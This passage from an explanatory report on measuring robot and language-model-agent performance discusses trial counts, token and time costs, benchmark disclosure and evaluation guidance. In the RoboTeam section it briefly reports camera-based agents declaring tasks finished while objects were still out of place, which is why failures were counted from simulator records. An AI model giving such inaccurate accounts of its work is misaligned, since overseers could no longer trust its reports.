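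The critic raised success only in later rounds, after it had learned from enough of the policy's own attempts, and mostly in the final insertion. With the critic and a better way of choosing what to practise, the policy's final success rate was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than a standard method's on the three tasks. It also completed more tasks per minute of robot time, with failures counted. Because the two methods practised on different attempts, the comparison can't show how much of either gain came from sampling.

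Drawing all the candidates in one batch, as Ankile and colleagues do, reduces the delay. Any remaining delay lowers throughput unless the success rate rises enough to offset it. Suppose the fast policy in the example above makes 60 decisions in a successful attempt, and sampling adds a 0.2-second wait to each. A successful attempt then takes 72 seconds, and the success rate must rise from 85% to 88% to keep throughput the same.

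Energy figures can omit this computation. *HolidayFactory 1.0* reports the electricity that the simulated robot's motors draw per completed job, including energy spent on failed attempts but excluding computers and sensors. If the motors averaged 100 watts and the computer 300, the figure would cover only a quarter of their combined use. A policy that sampled 16 candidate chunks per decision could use much more electricity than one that sampled a single chunk and still look just as efficient on this measure.

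### What a few physical trials can show

Physical trials take up a robot and usually a person, so researchers often run only a few dozen per condition. That is enough to detect large effects. The 95% confidence interval is 83% to 99% for the 29 successes in 30 towel trials and 5% to 30% for the 4 in 30, so the controller clearly made a difference. But 30 trials are too few to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 95%, which would take about 430 trials of each policy. A policy that fails on 9.5% of attempts would still succeed in all 30 trials one time in 20.

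Differences in speed can be easier to detect than differences in success rate, because every success also yields a time. Moon and colleagues' standard and retimed policies each stacked a pyramid of cups in 29 of 30 trials, but the standard policy took 6.02 seconds on average and the retimed policy took 3.50.

Counting each step of a trial separately can make a sample look larger than it is. Sung and colleagues tested two versions of a policy on a real arm that had to move three parts from a belt to a tray. At the faster belt speed, one version placed 17 of 72 parts and the other placed 3 of 72. But each version's 72 parts came from only 24 trials, and trouble with one part can make the robot late for the next. For this reason, *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends treating the whole run as the unit. Counted by trial, the first version placed the third part in 5 of 24 trials and the second in none.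 A difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

To guard against other errors, Ankile and colleagues tested competing policies in a shuffled order, hid from the operator which one was running, and gave each policy the same 50 starting arrangements within a round. They compared success rates only within a round, because the arrangements changed between rounds and conditions can drift from day to day.

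The starting arrangement of objects can affect the success rate more than the policy does. In one of Ankile and colleagues' examples, a policy succeeded 86% of the time overall, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the possible starting positions. It therefore succeeded about 47% of the time in that quarter and 99% elsewhere. A developer who placed the objects only in the easier positions could report nearly perfect success with the same robot, policy and time limit.

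## Robots controlled by language-model agents

By 2026, general language models could complete long robot manipulation jobs by calling tools and writing code, even though they seem too slow to control a robot arm. They take seconds to reply and sometimes reason for minutes, while learned policies make several decisions a second.

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of controlling robots with language-model agents to *Code as Policies*, a 2023 paper in which a language model wrote programs that controlled a robot. Many later systems gave the model a library of skills that people had written or trained in advance, such as a function that picks up a named object. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex reduced the need for that preparation. They could already explore unfamiliar software, run programs and fix errors, and they were able to explore a robot's control software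 in the same way.

With tool calling, the model calls one operation at a time, for example closing a gripper on an object 60 millimetres wide. The scaffold passes the call to the robot and returns the outcome, often with new camera images. If the model writes code instead, one program can carry out several operations, measure objects in the images and respond to a missed grasp. In either case, a learned policy can be one of the tools.

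When a language-model agent controls a robot, the model's reasoning affects the robot's result. The robot's arm often stands still while the model reasons, and every image or measurement lengthens the input that the model processes at its next step.

### A world that never pauses

*RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures time, tokens and failed steps on 36 simulated tasks of four types, in which agents control 4 to 16 robot arms. In Transport, the arms deliver items to target boards. In Mosaic, they build a picture from coloured cubes. In Relay, they pass long timbers from arm to arm in mid-air. In Dial, they find a hidden code by turning knobs that spring back unless an arm holds them. The agents see camera images and the state of their own arms, but never the true positions of objects. The simulation keeps running while the agents think.

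Fan and colleagues told the agents to keep trying but did not tell them the 24-hour time limit. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 28 of the 36 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 27. None of the other four models completed more than three.

GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 3.5 hours and 218 million input tokens per task. The whole set took 258 hours and 27 billion tokens, or 9.2 hours and about 965 million tokens per completed task. The medians are much lower partly because five failed tasks ran to the 24-hour limit, using 120 of the 258 hours. About 98% of the tokens came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, the input cost is about an eighth of what it would be at full price.

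The agents spent 58% of their time thinking, 37% using the robot and 5% running their own code. In one recorded run, at least one agent was thinking 90% of the time, but at least one arm was moving only 43% of the time. A faster model would therefore shorten these jobs more than a faster arm would.

Much of the agents' work was locating objects. Fan and colleagues also ran GPT-6.1 Sol as a single agent with the true positions of all objects in place of camera images. It completed all 36 tasks with 3.9 billion tokens, and only 0.3% of its grasps failed. A single agent with cameras completed 27 tasks with 17.1 billion tokens, and 33% of its grasps failed. Position data doesn't account for the whole difference, because the agent that had it also processed no images and could read the evaluator's record of progress. Agents with cameras sometimes declared a task finished while objects were still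 a few millimetres out of place.

### Completed jobs and failed steps

RoboTeam also reports how often individual steps fail. A step is the smallest unit of progress, such as placing one cube or taking hold of a timber in a handover. It counts as failed if any attempt at it fails, even if a later one succeeds. Fan and colleagues identified failures from the records of the robot tool and the simulator, so the figures don't depend on what the agents reported.

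| Task type | Tasks completed, of 9 | Steps that failed at least once, median task |
|---|---|---|
| Dial | 8 | 13% |
| Mosaic | 5 | 23% |
| Transport | 7 | 37% |
| Relay | 8 | 100% |

Over all 36 tasks, the median was 34%. In the median Relay task, every handover failed at least once, yet the agents completed eight of the nine Relay tasks. The completion rate alone would make Relay look like one of the easiest jobs. The agents could succeed because a timber dropped in the simulator is undamaged and usually still within reach. On a real production line, a dropped part might crack, damage a gripper or stop the line while someone clears it up.

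Reports should also give the number of steps alongside the step failure rate. The median Relay task has seven steps and the median Mosaic task has 162, so a 23% failure rate in Mosaic means that about 37 cubes went wrong. If each failure ruined a $10 part, the Relay job would waste $70 and the Mosaic job $370. Both figures are minimums, because a step that failed ten times counts the same as one that failed once.

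Some mistakes could not be undone, even in simulation. In one Dial task, a module slipped from a gripper and fell to the floor. The agents spent the rest of the 24 hours trying to lift it using another module as a tool, and dropped that one too. In a repeated Transport run, the agents gave up after 0.9 hours because a cube they needed had fallen out of reach and there was no spare.

Fan and colleagues ran the 12 tasks at the hardest level three times and completed 10, 8 and 9 of them, an average of 75%. Every task succeeded at least once, so pass@3 was 100%. Only six succeeded all three times, so pass^3, the measure a factory would care about most, was 50%.

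### One agent or one per arm

The figures above come from Fan and colleagues' adaptive system, in which one agent starts out controlling all the arms and creates temporary helpers when it can share the work. They compared it with three fixed arrangements, all using GPT-6.1 Sol. The hierarchical and decentralized systems both have one agent per arm, but only the hierarchical system has a controller above them. The single-agent system uses one agent to run all the arms.

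| System | Tasks completed | Median time per task | Total time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 27 | 8.7 hours | 407 hours | 17.1 billion |
| Adaptive | 28 | 3.5 hours | 258 hours | 27.0 billion |
| Decentralized | 29 | 4.2 hours | 199 hours | 45.3 billion |
| Hierarchical | 29 | 3.1 hours | 204 hours | 51.7 billion |

Apart from the three runs at the hardest level, each system attempted each task only once, so the differences in completed tasks aren't meaningful. The differences in time and tokens are large. The single agent used a third as many tokens as the hierarchical system but took twice as long in total. On the tasks with the most arms, its median time was 22 hours, compared with 5.5 for the hierarchical system. Teams of software agents often use extra tokens without solving more tasks. The hierarchical system did too, but it finished sooner because several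 arms could work at once.

Within six hours, the three systems with several agents had each completed 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent only 14, but by 24 hours the single agent had caught up. A six-hour limit would therefore have made the teams look much more capable, when the main difference was that they finished tasks sooner.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. Claude Opus 5.5 could also create helpers, but it did not in 20 of the 36 tasks. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it completed 27 tasks in 176 hours with 17.7 billion tokens. It took less time than any of GPT-6.1 Sol's systems and used about as many tokens as the one that used the fewest. It spent a smaller share of its time on reasoning and a larger share on running programs.

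### 25 billion tokens for one task

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 25.0 billion input tokens and 316 hours on the same 36 tasks and completed one. GPT-6.1 Sol used 27.0 billion tokens in the adaptive system and completed 28. The token counts show that DeepSeek's low score did not come from a tight budget. A larger budget probably wouldn't have helped it much, because 67% of its grasps failed and it rarely changed its approach. One of its arms failed 51 grasps in a row.

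Tokens per success would favour a weaker system here, as such ratios often do. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three tasks with 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.2 billion per success, while the hierarchical team completed 29 tasks at 1.8 billion per success. Kimi's runs usually ended early, after a median of 1.2 hours.

### Writing programs instead of single commands

One way to reduce the compute used for thinking and rereading is to do more with each model call. Si and colleagues compared two ways of connecting GPT-6 Astra to a robot: tool calling and PyRUA-Lean, an interface through which the model writes short Python programs. Both versions had the same basic operations, including learned policies for grasping and similar skills.

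In one task, the robot had to move a bowl from a stove to a plate. With tool calling, the model requested most movements separately and received three camera images after each. It finished on its 17th call, after 33 images and 816,000 input tokens. With PyRUA-Lean, the model located both objects in its first program, then wrote more programs that moved the arm, checked the result and continued only if the movement had worked. It finished on its sixth call, after five images and 156,000 tokens.

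Si and colleagues ran each version once on 700 simulated task instances from three benchmarks. Success rose from 63.1% with tool calling to 71.7% with PyRUA-Lean. On the 406 instances that both versions solved, PyRUA-Lean used about half as many calls and 65% fewer input tokens. When Si and colleagues changed the tool-calling version on one benchmark to return images only on request, its success fell from 83.0% to 68.5% and its token use stayed about the same, so returning fewer images would not have achieved these reductions on its own.

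The limit on model calls explains part of the gain in success. Each attempt at a task allowed 40 calls, or 100 for the longest tasks, and a program counted as one call however many movements it made. PyRUA-Lean solved 96 instances that tool calling did not, and in 52 of those, tool calling had run out of calls. If a higher limit had let tool calling solve all 52, the gap would have shrunk from 8.6 points to about one.

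Written instructions also account for part of PyRUA-Lean's lead in task success. On two of the benchmarks, both versions received guides to operating the robot. Without these guides, the lead fell from 11.0 to 4.0 points on LIBERO-PRO, which tests single-arm tasks, and from 9.2 to 2.8 points on RoboTwin 2.0, which tests two-armed tasks. PyRUA-Lean still used far fewer tokens on the tasks both versions solved, so the evidence that it saves tokens is stronger than the evidence that it solves more tasks.

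### The saving when failures count

The table below gives the cost of tool calling as a multiple of PyRUA-Lean's cost, both when Si and colleagues counted only the successes the two methods shared and when they counted everything. In RoboCasa365, a kitchen benchmark, atomic tasks need a single skill and composite tasks combine several.

| Benchmark | Tasks both solved | All episodes |
|---|---|---|
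| LIBERO-PRO | 3.1 times | 2.5 times |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| RoboCasa365, composite | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| RoboCasa365, atomic | 1.2 times | 1.0 times |

The saving disappeared on the atomic tasks, where an average episode cost $0.94 with tool calling and $0.96 with PyRUA-Lean. When either version failed, it tended to use most of its 40 calls, and PyRUA-Lean used more tokens per call on these tasks. PyRUA-Lean still succeeded more often, so its cost per success was slightly lower, at $1.11 compared with $1.19. On LIBERO-PRO, most of the saving remained.

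The paper does not compare speed. Si and colleagues counted calls to the model because response times from their shared model service varied too much. Halving the calls would usually save time too, but the total time also depends on how long each program moves the arm.

### Success and cost as turns increase

Chu and colleagues gave coding agents even less preparation. Their system, OpenRUA, gives the agent a terminal, documentation and a few example scripts for ROS 2, the standard software for connecting a robot's sensors and motors, and the agent writes the rest of the code. Claude Opus 5 solved 87.0% of 800 LIBERO-PRO episodes with no robot training.

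Chu and colleagues recorded the turn (one model response) at which each success came in the 200 longest of those episodes. Opus 5 had solved 50% by turn 100 and 70% by turn 200. Its final rate was only 72.5%, although the limit was 500 turns. They took these figures from the runs with the 500-turn limit and did not rerun the agent with shorter limits.

| Model and effort setting | Success rate | Average cost per episode | Cost per success |
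|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 24.0% | $22.40 | $93.30 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 72.5% | $13.70 | $18.90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 75.0% | $8.40 | $11.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 62.5% | $11.80 | $19.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 69.0% | $10.00 | $14.40 |

Sonnet 5 has the lowest price per token of the three Claude models but the highest cost per success, because its episodes were long and most of them failed. It had solved only 1% by turn 100, so a tight turn limit would have made it look almost useless. For GPT-6 Astra, higher reasoning effort coincided with more successes and a lower total cost. The gap of 13 successes in 200 could be chance, but the result is a reason not to assume that more thinking per turn makes a task more expensive.

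More turns can't fix every failure. Chu and colleagues examined 413 failed episodes with Opus 5 across three benchmarks. In 140 of them, the agent used up its budget dealing with machine behaviour that the documentation did not mention, such as a mobile base that shifted when the arm pushed against something. In another 79, it failed to meet a requirement that the instructions left out. For example, in 14 drawer tasks it pulled the drawer out by 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped, but the benchmark required more than 140.

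The scoring rule was also lenient because it counted an episode as a success if the goal condition held at any moment, even if the robot then knocked the object over. RoboTeam scores episodes by their final state, so its completion rates reflect a stricter standard.

### Time limits and fresh starts on physical puzzles

Agents had more trouble with tasks that leave little room for error. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents on 90 simulated puzzles, such as separating hooked pieces of metal or threading a rope. In one version, the agent could read the simulator's full state and reset the scene any number of times, while in the other it had cameras and a single attempt. Most puzzles had a time limit of 190 minutes.

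| | Solved in 1 hour | Solved in 2 hours | Solved by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with simulator access | 46% | 68% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with simulator access | 39% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra, cameras and one attempt | 17% | 29% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, cameras and one attempt | 11% | 24% | 29% |

With simulator access, Opus 5.5 leads at two hours, but GPT-6 Astra leads at the full time limit. These agents could see how much time remained and paced themselves, so the results might have been different with an actual two-hour limit. RoboTeam's agents didn't know their limit, so its results at shorter times are easier to trust.

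In 69% of the failed runs, the agent either used up its budget or gave up because it judged that time was short. Longer limits might have helped some failed runs, since GPT-6 Astra was still solving puzzles in the last half hour, but many would probably have stayed stuck. Only 7% of failed runs had passed more than half of the puzzle's stages, and about half of a sample were stuck on one step that had already taken at least a third of the run.

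Letting the model reset the scene helped more clearly. Wang and colleagues retested GPT-6 Astra on 15 puzzles it had solved with simulator access but failed with cameras. With cameras, it succeeded in 24% of 45 new runs without resets and 42% with them. When it was also given the shapes, positions and internal state of the parts, resets raised its success from 71% to 93%. Resetting a simulator takes no manual work, but a person has to untangle a real rope and put it back.

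Even a large token limit can end many runs. RoboARC normally stopped a run when it reached 100 million input tokens, including cached ones, and counted the run as a failure. It raised the limit to 500 million for Kimi 3.1 Pro because that model's scaffold counted cached tokens again at every request. GPT-6.1 Sol used a median of 218 million tokens per RoboTeam task, so RoboARC's usual limit would have ended more than half of its RoboTeam runs.

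### What pausing the world hides

Pausing a simulator's clock hides far more delay with a language model than with a learned policy. In OpenRUA's tests, simulated time advances only when a control program is moving the robot, so a falling object would stay in midair even if the model reasoned for ten minutes. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure the effect of this delay in a changing scene.

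In one RoboARC run, GPT-6 Astra took 50 minutes to separate two hooked pieces, but only two minutes passed in the simulation. It did not move the arms for the first 30 minutes. RoboARC counts thinking time toward its time limit, but the scene does not change while the agent thinks. The measured time also includes the simulator's calculations, which took nearly half of an agent's time on some of the hardest puzzles. It is therefore a poor estimate of how long a real robot would need. For learned policies, the simulator waits for every reply and ignores the delay.

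A test accounts for thinking time more realistically when the world keeps moving while the agents think. RoboTeam's arms must keep hold of timbers and spring-loaded dials while the agents decide what to do, and other arms may get in their way. But Fan and colleagues chose tasks that don't need fast reactions, and most objects stay where an arm leaves them. A part on a conveyor belt would be out of reach before the agent replied. They also didn't run the same tasks with the world paused, so their results don't show how many failures the delay caused.

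### Work done before the test

Token counts exclude the work that people and models do before an episode starts, which may be substantial. Si and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. Its average success rate was 51.6%, compared with 32.3% for the best entry on the public leaderboard. An episode cost about $2.40 and lasted 12.7 minutes. These figures exclude the time spent writing a library of movement and measurement functions for that robot, with its camera positions and table height built in.

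Training a small open model to write the same kind of programs raised its success on unfamiliar tasks from 18.8% to 44.1%. The training took 3,840 practice episodes and about 12 hours on eight GPUs. It is a fixed cost, like the search for cheaper prompts described earlier.

Differences in preparation also complicate OpenRUA's comparisons with other systems. ASPIRE built a library of skills in separate practice runs before its test. RHO developed its programs on the first ten trials of each task, and its reported results cover all 100 trials, including those ten. OpenRUA's agents started every episode with no memory of earlier ones, so its lead over these systems is more impressive than the scores alone suggest. But Chu and colleagues took the other systems' results from published papers, and the systems used different models, so the lead can't be credited to the interface.

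Learned policies require more work upfront in demonstrations and training, which is easy to overlook, but this work sometimes leads to better results. On a RoboDojo task that requires pressing a button a set number of times, the best learned policy succeeded in 96% of episodes and PyRUA-Lean succeeded in none.

### From simulation to real arms

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation, which tolerates things that hardware would not. Wang and colleagues replayed 250 solved RoboARC runs and found six in which part of the robot pressed on a fixture with a force of 2.5 to 7.5 kilonewtons, about the weight of a 250- to 760-kilogram load, which the rules allowed. In 127 of the 412 puzzle runs solved with cameras and one attempt, an arm pushed at the limit of its motors. A real arm pushing that hard might stop, bend the part or break.

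Precision is another obstacle. For one of the hardest puzzles, the recorded solution failed when it was shifted by less than a tenth of a millimetre. A robot that repeated those movements without checking its sensors would be unlikely to succeed. An agent that measures and corrects as it goes could do better, but it would have to handle noise, missing depth readings and calibration errors from its cameras. Chu and colleagues add that an agent's own safety checks may be wrong or absent, so a physical robot needs independent limits on its motion and an emergency stop.

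Wang and colleagues ran one small physical test. Two agents each played eight consecutive trials of a buzz-wire game, in which a robot arm guides a loop along a bent wire without touching it. GPT-6 Astra covered an average of 65% of the wire in its first four trials and 94% in its last four, and reached the end twice. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 35% and then 63%. GPT-6 Astra had also covered more of the wire in the simulated versions of the game. Both agents improved with practice, so the eight trials are not independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. The game is also unusually safe for a robot, because a mistake ends the trial without dropping or breaking anything.

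## What is disclosed and what guidance asks for

Researchers began asking for compute figures alongside scores before language-model agents were common. In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues treated the compute needed for a machine-learning result as proportional to the product of three numbers: the compute used to run the model on one example, the size of the training set, and the number of tuning experiments. They wanted authors to report the number of floating-point operations used to produce each result. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) found that which of two models scored better could depend on how many settings their developers had tried. It proposed plotting the expected score of the best setting against the number tried, in effect a budget curve for tuning. Both papers dealt mainly with training, so a developer could follow their advice and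 still not report how much compute the finished model used on a test.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines what benchmark authors publish about their own tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had found two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but still could not decide which report to cite. The reports used different scaffolds, and it was no longer clear which version of the official scaffold had produced its score.

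Eight of the twelve papers introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and MLE-bench. The other four introduced older benchmarks that don't involve agents, such as HumanEval and GSM8K. One auditor read each paper and its public code repository and scored five fields as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (complete). A paper's overall score is the average of the fields that apply to it.

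| Field | What the auditor looked for | Agent papers | Older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | Not scored |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling settings, run date, attempts and how they were combined | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or elapsed time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
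| Failures | Number of failures of each kind, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All fields | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper earned full marks for its harness, mainly because none identified its software environment by a digest, a code computed from the environment's exact contents. Several gave only a label, which a maintainer can later attach to different contents.

All eight agent papers scored zero for cost, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that none disclosed inference cost in any form. That conclusion is slightly too strong. AgentBench reported roughly 4,000 and 13,000 model calls, and the audit's rules allow half a point for such a number, but the auditor gave none. For MLE-bench and OSWorld, the auditor used only the abstract and the code repository because the web versions of the papers failed to load. The full MLE-bench paper reports computing hours and one agent's token counts. Crediting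 AgentBench and MLE-bench would raise the average for agent benchmarks from 0.38 to 0.41, but most of the eight papers still disclosed nothing about cost.

The comparison with older benchmarks is less reliable. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, received full marks for cost because its paper reported the computation and emissions of training. SWE-bench received zero, although its paper also reported how long a model was trained. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field pulls the agent papers' average down, but removing that field lowers the average to 0.36. With both the harness and cost fields removed, agent papers still average well below older ones, at 0.48 compared with 0.71.

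Twelve well-known papers are a small sample, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the scores. All the papers date from 2024 or earlier and describe tests that benchmark authors ran when they introduced their benchmarks, so a developer who published a SWE-bench score in 2026 may have disclosed far more or far less. The audit found no false statements, and every zero was for an omission, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi put more hope in software that writes the record automatically than in stricter reviewers.

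The same problem is more serious for systems that do research, since a developer can run one many times and publish the best paper it writes. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, list accounting for inference budgets as a reporting gap for such systems. Of the 24 systems they examined, 20 had public code, but only nine came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. They also recorded whether developers disclosed how they had selected their results, but they treat those figures as rough because two people coding the same papers agreed less often on this than on whether files were public.

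### Newer benchmark papers

Some benchmark papers from 2026 disclose much more than the twelve in the audit. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, specifies one trial per task, a 16,384-token budget for the agent, at most 30 turns, and time limits of four minutes per step and 20 minutes per task. Its cost figure covers only the agent, not the models that simulate the user and judge the result. That is the right choice for buyers, who would not need those models. The figure also does not account for caching, so an actual bill could be much lower.

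*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), in which agents reproduce scientific results, sets time limits of four to 72 hours depending on the task. It separately records how long the agent worked, how long its submission took to rerun, and how long grading took. Adding these times together would make the agent look slower than it is. The benchmark leaves missing usage data blank instead of estimating them. It also separates faults in the testing equipment from failures by the agent.

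Full disclosure can expose a weakness in a comparison. *PAST-Bench* (2026) runs one model in several scaffolds and publishes the stopping rule for each. Agent-Zero can run for up to 1,200 seconds, while the other scaffolds must stop after 300. The scaffolds also differ in how often they retry failed model calls. If Agent-Zero scored higher, its longer time limit might be the reason. Comparisons between runs of the same scaffold avoid this problem because the settings are the same. Without the published rules, readers could not tell which comparisons are affected.

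A recorded number can also be a misleading measure of effort. In *gwBenchmarks* (2026), agents had to try at least 20 approaches to each problem in gravitational-wave astronomy. Of the 87 combinations of agent and benchmark with detailed records, 69 had between 20 and 24 approaches, including 32 with exactly 20. The count mostly reflects the instruction to reach 20. Later approaches were typically no better than earlier ones, so listing "20 approaches" beside each score would overstate how much the agents searched.

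The same paper compares the limits that other evaluators use. METR limits time and tokens, SWE-Bench Pro limits turns, Humanity's Last Exam limits answer length, and Epoch AI limits total tokens on FrontierMath. Saying that two models had "the same budget" therefore means little without the unit.

### Developers' headline scores

Launch announcements reach more readers than benchmark papers, and their footnotes can change what a score means. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it published two scores on SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% and 70.3%. It explained in an appendix that the higher score came from making several parallel attempts at each task, discarding repairs that broke the project's visible tests, and using a scoring model to choose among the rest.

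The two scores also covered different sets of tasks. The 70.3% came from the 489 tasks that worked on Anthropic's equipment, out of 500 in the full benchmark. With one attempt, the model scored 63.7% on those 489 tasks, so the extra attempts added 6.6 points, not the eight points that separate the main figures. Anthropic disclosed this comparison and described its selection method in some detail, but it did not give the number of attempts or their cost. A buyer could not tell whether the higher score would cost five or a hundred times as much as the lower one.

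Anthropic used similar methods for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Opus 4 scored 72.5% in the standard setup and 79.4% with parallel attempts, and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 80.2%. Parallel attempts raised each model's score by about seven points, while the two models differed by less than one point in either setup. Anyone comparing a rival's single-attempt score with the higher figures would mostly have measured the effect of Anthropic's extra attempts. Anthropic's main score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, 77.2%, was an average over ten runs with one attempt per task. This is a better main score because it describes ordinary use and reduces the effect of a lucky run.

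xAI's charts for Grok 3, also published in February 2025, caused a public dispute. The company reported 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, using a majority vote over 64 answers. Its chart showed vote scores for the Grok 3 models but only a single-answer score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected, and TechCrunch reported that with one answer both Grok 3 models scored below o3-mini-high. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models.

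Babuschkin's reply does not justify the comparison. A vote over 64 answers uses about 64 times as many output tokens as a single answer, and o3-mini-high might also have improved with a vote. xAI had named its method but was wrong to compare its result directly with one from a different method. Two charts, one scoring every model on a single answer and the other on a vote over 64, would have avoided the dispute, and either could have shown the cost per question.

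Reasoning effort settings now create the same uncertainty, because "high" and "max" mean different things at different companies. A developer that publishes its effort setting should also publish the average number of tokens used, so that readers can compare that number across companies.

### NIST's draft and the comments on it

The most relevant guidance for agents is NIST AI 800-2, a draft released on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. It is voluntary and intended for technical staff who test language models and agents. Its nine practices cover choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

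The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a submission from a group that works on AI safety credentials, praises the draft's treatment of agents. The group says the draft treats the scaffold as an evaluation setting, discusses budgets in tokens, time and cost, and covers stopping conditions for open-ended tasks. If evaluators documented all of these, readers could see whether a low score might come from a tight limit.

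The draft is less firm about repeated attempts. It lists the number of trials per task among the settings an evaluator can choose and presents it as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University argue in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that several runs per task should be a basic requirement, because a single run cannot show whether an agent's failures are predictable.

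The Princeton researchers run each task five times, which is enough to estimate consistency across a whole benchmark but not on any one task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all five runs 59% of the time. The researchers also measure whether an agent uses similar resources from run to run. This measure deserves more attention than it gets, because occasional very expensive runs make an agent hard to budget for even if it always succeeds.

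Their proposal suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a customer can rely on an agent. It is harder to justify for someone estimating average success on new work, who usually gains more from extra tasks than from repeated runs. Requiring five runs everywhere would push evaluators with fixed budgets towards smaller benchmarks. The researchers also ask evaluators not to present a single run as proof that a system is reliable, which they can do without any extra runs.

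NIST has since turned to other kinds of evaluation. In November 2026 it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about a draft on measuring uplift, or how much a system improves what people can do. Comments on the draft are open until February 22.

### International guidance and a shared format

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide to automated evaluations. The guide was the first best-practice document from the Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide does not cover agent evaluations, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them and refers evaluators to NIST's draft and an example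 protocol from METR for the rest.

Within its scope, the guide covers most of what went wrong in the Grok 3 charts. It advises evaluators to report the reasoning effort beside the result, and to document how many trials they ran and how they combined them, whether by averaging, majority vote or pass@k. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider and the code used. Its advice on cost is meant to help evaluators with limited money choose how many tasks and trials to run, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still publish a score without reporting what it cost to obtain.

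The guide also warns against choosing settings on the tasks used for the final score. Suppose a developer tries six budgets and effort levels on a full benchmark and publishes the best result. Some of that result will be due to luck, even if the developer correctly states "one attempt per task" in a footnote. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for the final test, which leaves only 20 to 30 tasks on a benchmark of 100. With 25 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is ten percentage points, too large for most comparisons. The guide notes that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage, and a developer with a small benchmark would do better to tune on a different one.

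Evaluators can also preregister a test by writing down and approving the plan before they begin. This would prevent them from picking a favourable token cap after seeing the budget curve. They could still explore other budgets later, provided they label those results as additions to the plan.

Every Eval Ever, the repository that holds the CocoaBench records described earlier, uses a shared format so that results can be compared even though leaderboards, papers and company announcements present them in incompatible ways. The format cannot supply a token count that a developer never published, so for many older results it can only show that the information is missing.

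NIST's draft, the Network's guide and the shared format are all voluntary. The closest thing to an obligation in the Network's guide is a reference to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. But companies choose whether to sign the code, and requiring reproducibility is much less specific than requiring a list of token counts.

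Leaderboard maintainers have more immediate power because they can refuse an entry. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that maintainers accept a standard record with each score and show in the public table which fields the developer filled in. This needs no agreement between companies. ARC Prize already makes cost a condition of reporting a result, and developers still submit their models. The rule does not cover scores that a company publishes only in its own announcement, which often attract the most attention.

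### Is disclosure too expensive?

Developers and evaluators have little reason to object to the work of recording what happened in a run. Providers already return token counts with each response, so a scaffold only has to add them up and save them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to each of two open-source agent programs to save a record at the end of every run. Recovering the same information months later can take days, and is sometimes impossible because the provider now uses the same name for a different model.

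Repeating the test is expensive. HAL's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, so five runs of each would have cost about $200,000. MirrorCode's longest attempt cost $2,600. Requiring repeated runs that only large companies can afford would leave independent evaluators, who have the least reason to overstate a system's performance, with less to publish.

Evaluators can reduce the expense by stopping once they have run enough tasks to support a decision. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays finished benchmark results in different orders to find the smallest number of tasks that would have supported the same choice between two agents. The evaluator first sets the acceptable rate of wrong conclusions, the share of comparisons that may remain undecided, and the groups of tasks that every partial test must include. The method needs complete results to replay, so it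 helps most with established benchmarks. If a new agent fails in an unfamiliar pattern, the number of tasks that was enough for older agents may be too small.

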